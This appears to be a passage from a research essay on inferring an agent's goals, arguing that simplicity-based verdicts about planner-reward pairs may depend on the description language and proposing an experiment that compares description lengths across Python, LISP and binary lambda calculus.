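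A known reason to expect such dependence is that different rewards can fit the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as the number of green exits and the number of left exits an agent reaches. A learner can imitate the expert by matching its total for every feature, but those totals do not determine the weights. In mazes where the green exit is always on the left, the two totals are always equal, so any split of the weight between green and left fits equally well. Features also inevitably leave out things the expert cared about.

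The same work cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned from environments that differ enough in how actions change them will transfer to new environments, even if the reward is not fully identified. Some of the remaining ambiguity is then harmless. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any such guarantee requires an assumption about the planner.

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests a way to test assumptions of this kind. Researchers could use psychologists' formal models of how people infer one another's goals to check whether a learned reward function is robust to different assumptions about how minds work. This would vary the planner rather than the notation. A verifier needs to vary both, because a description of a planner-reward pair has to include the planner.

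### The missing experiment

None of these results shows how often a verdict about a system's goal changes when only the language changes. The string experiments changed the language but did not involve goals, and the work on goals shows how much a vocabulary could matter but not how often it reverses a ranking.

To measure this directly, researchers could freeze about thirty small agents and record what each does in every possible situation. For each agent, they would list twenty planner-reward pairs that produce exactly that behaviour, including the degenerate pairs, pairs with opposite goals, and pairs that differ in what they count as a mistake. Since every pair would fit the behaviour perfectly, any difference in the odds would come from the language.

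Teams of programmers would then write every pair as briefly as they could in several existing languages, such as Python, LISP and binary lambda calculus. A computer would test each planner on its paired reward function and on a large sample of others, to confirm that the teams were describing the same thing. Since nobody can prove that a description is the shortest possible, two teams would work independently in each language. The differences between their results would show how much of the variation came from the programmers rather than the language.

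Twenty pairs give 190 comparisons for each agent, or 5,700 in total. For each comparison, the researchers would record the lead in every language and whether its direction changed. The most useful result would be how often changing the language reverses a lead of a given size. If one in five leads of 50 bits reversed but only one in a thousand leads of 500 bits, a verifier could set a margin of 500 bits and know roughly how much risk remained. The researchers should report pairs of similar length separately, because the overall correlation for IMP2 hid the fact that there was no agreement at all within each length.

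An easier version could be to translate the 98 games that Davidson and colleagues collected into a second language and check, for each of the 4,753 possible pairs, whether the same game is shorter in both languages. This would leave out planners, but it would test real human goals in languages that nobody designed for the purpose.

Even the full experiment would show only how often languages disagree, not which is right. To study that, the researchers could include some agents whose code contains an explicit reward function and a separate planner, like the two programs for Alice's poker hand. They could then check which languages rank each agent's actual pair first. A language that did well on those agents might still do badly on trained networks, whose goals nobody wrote down.
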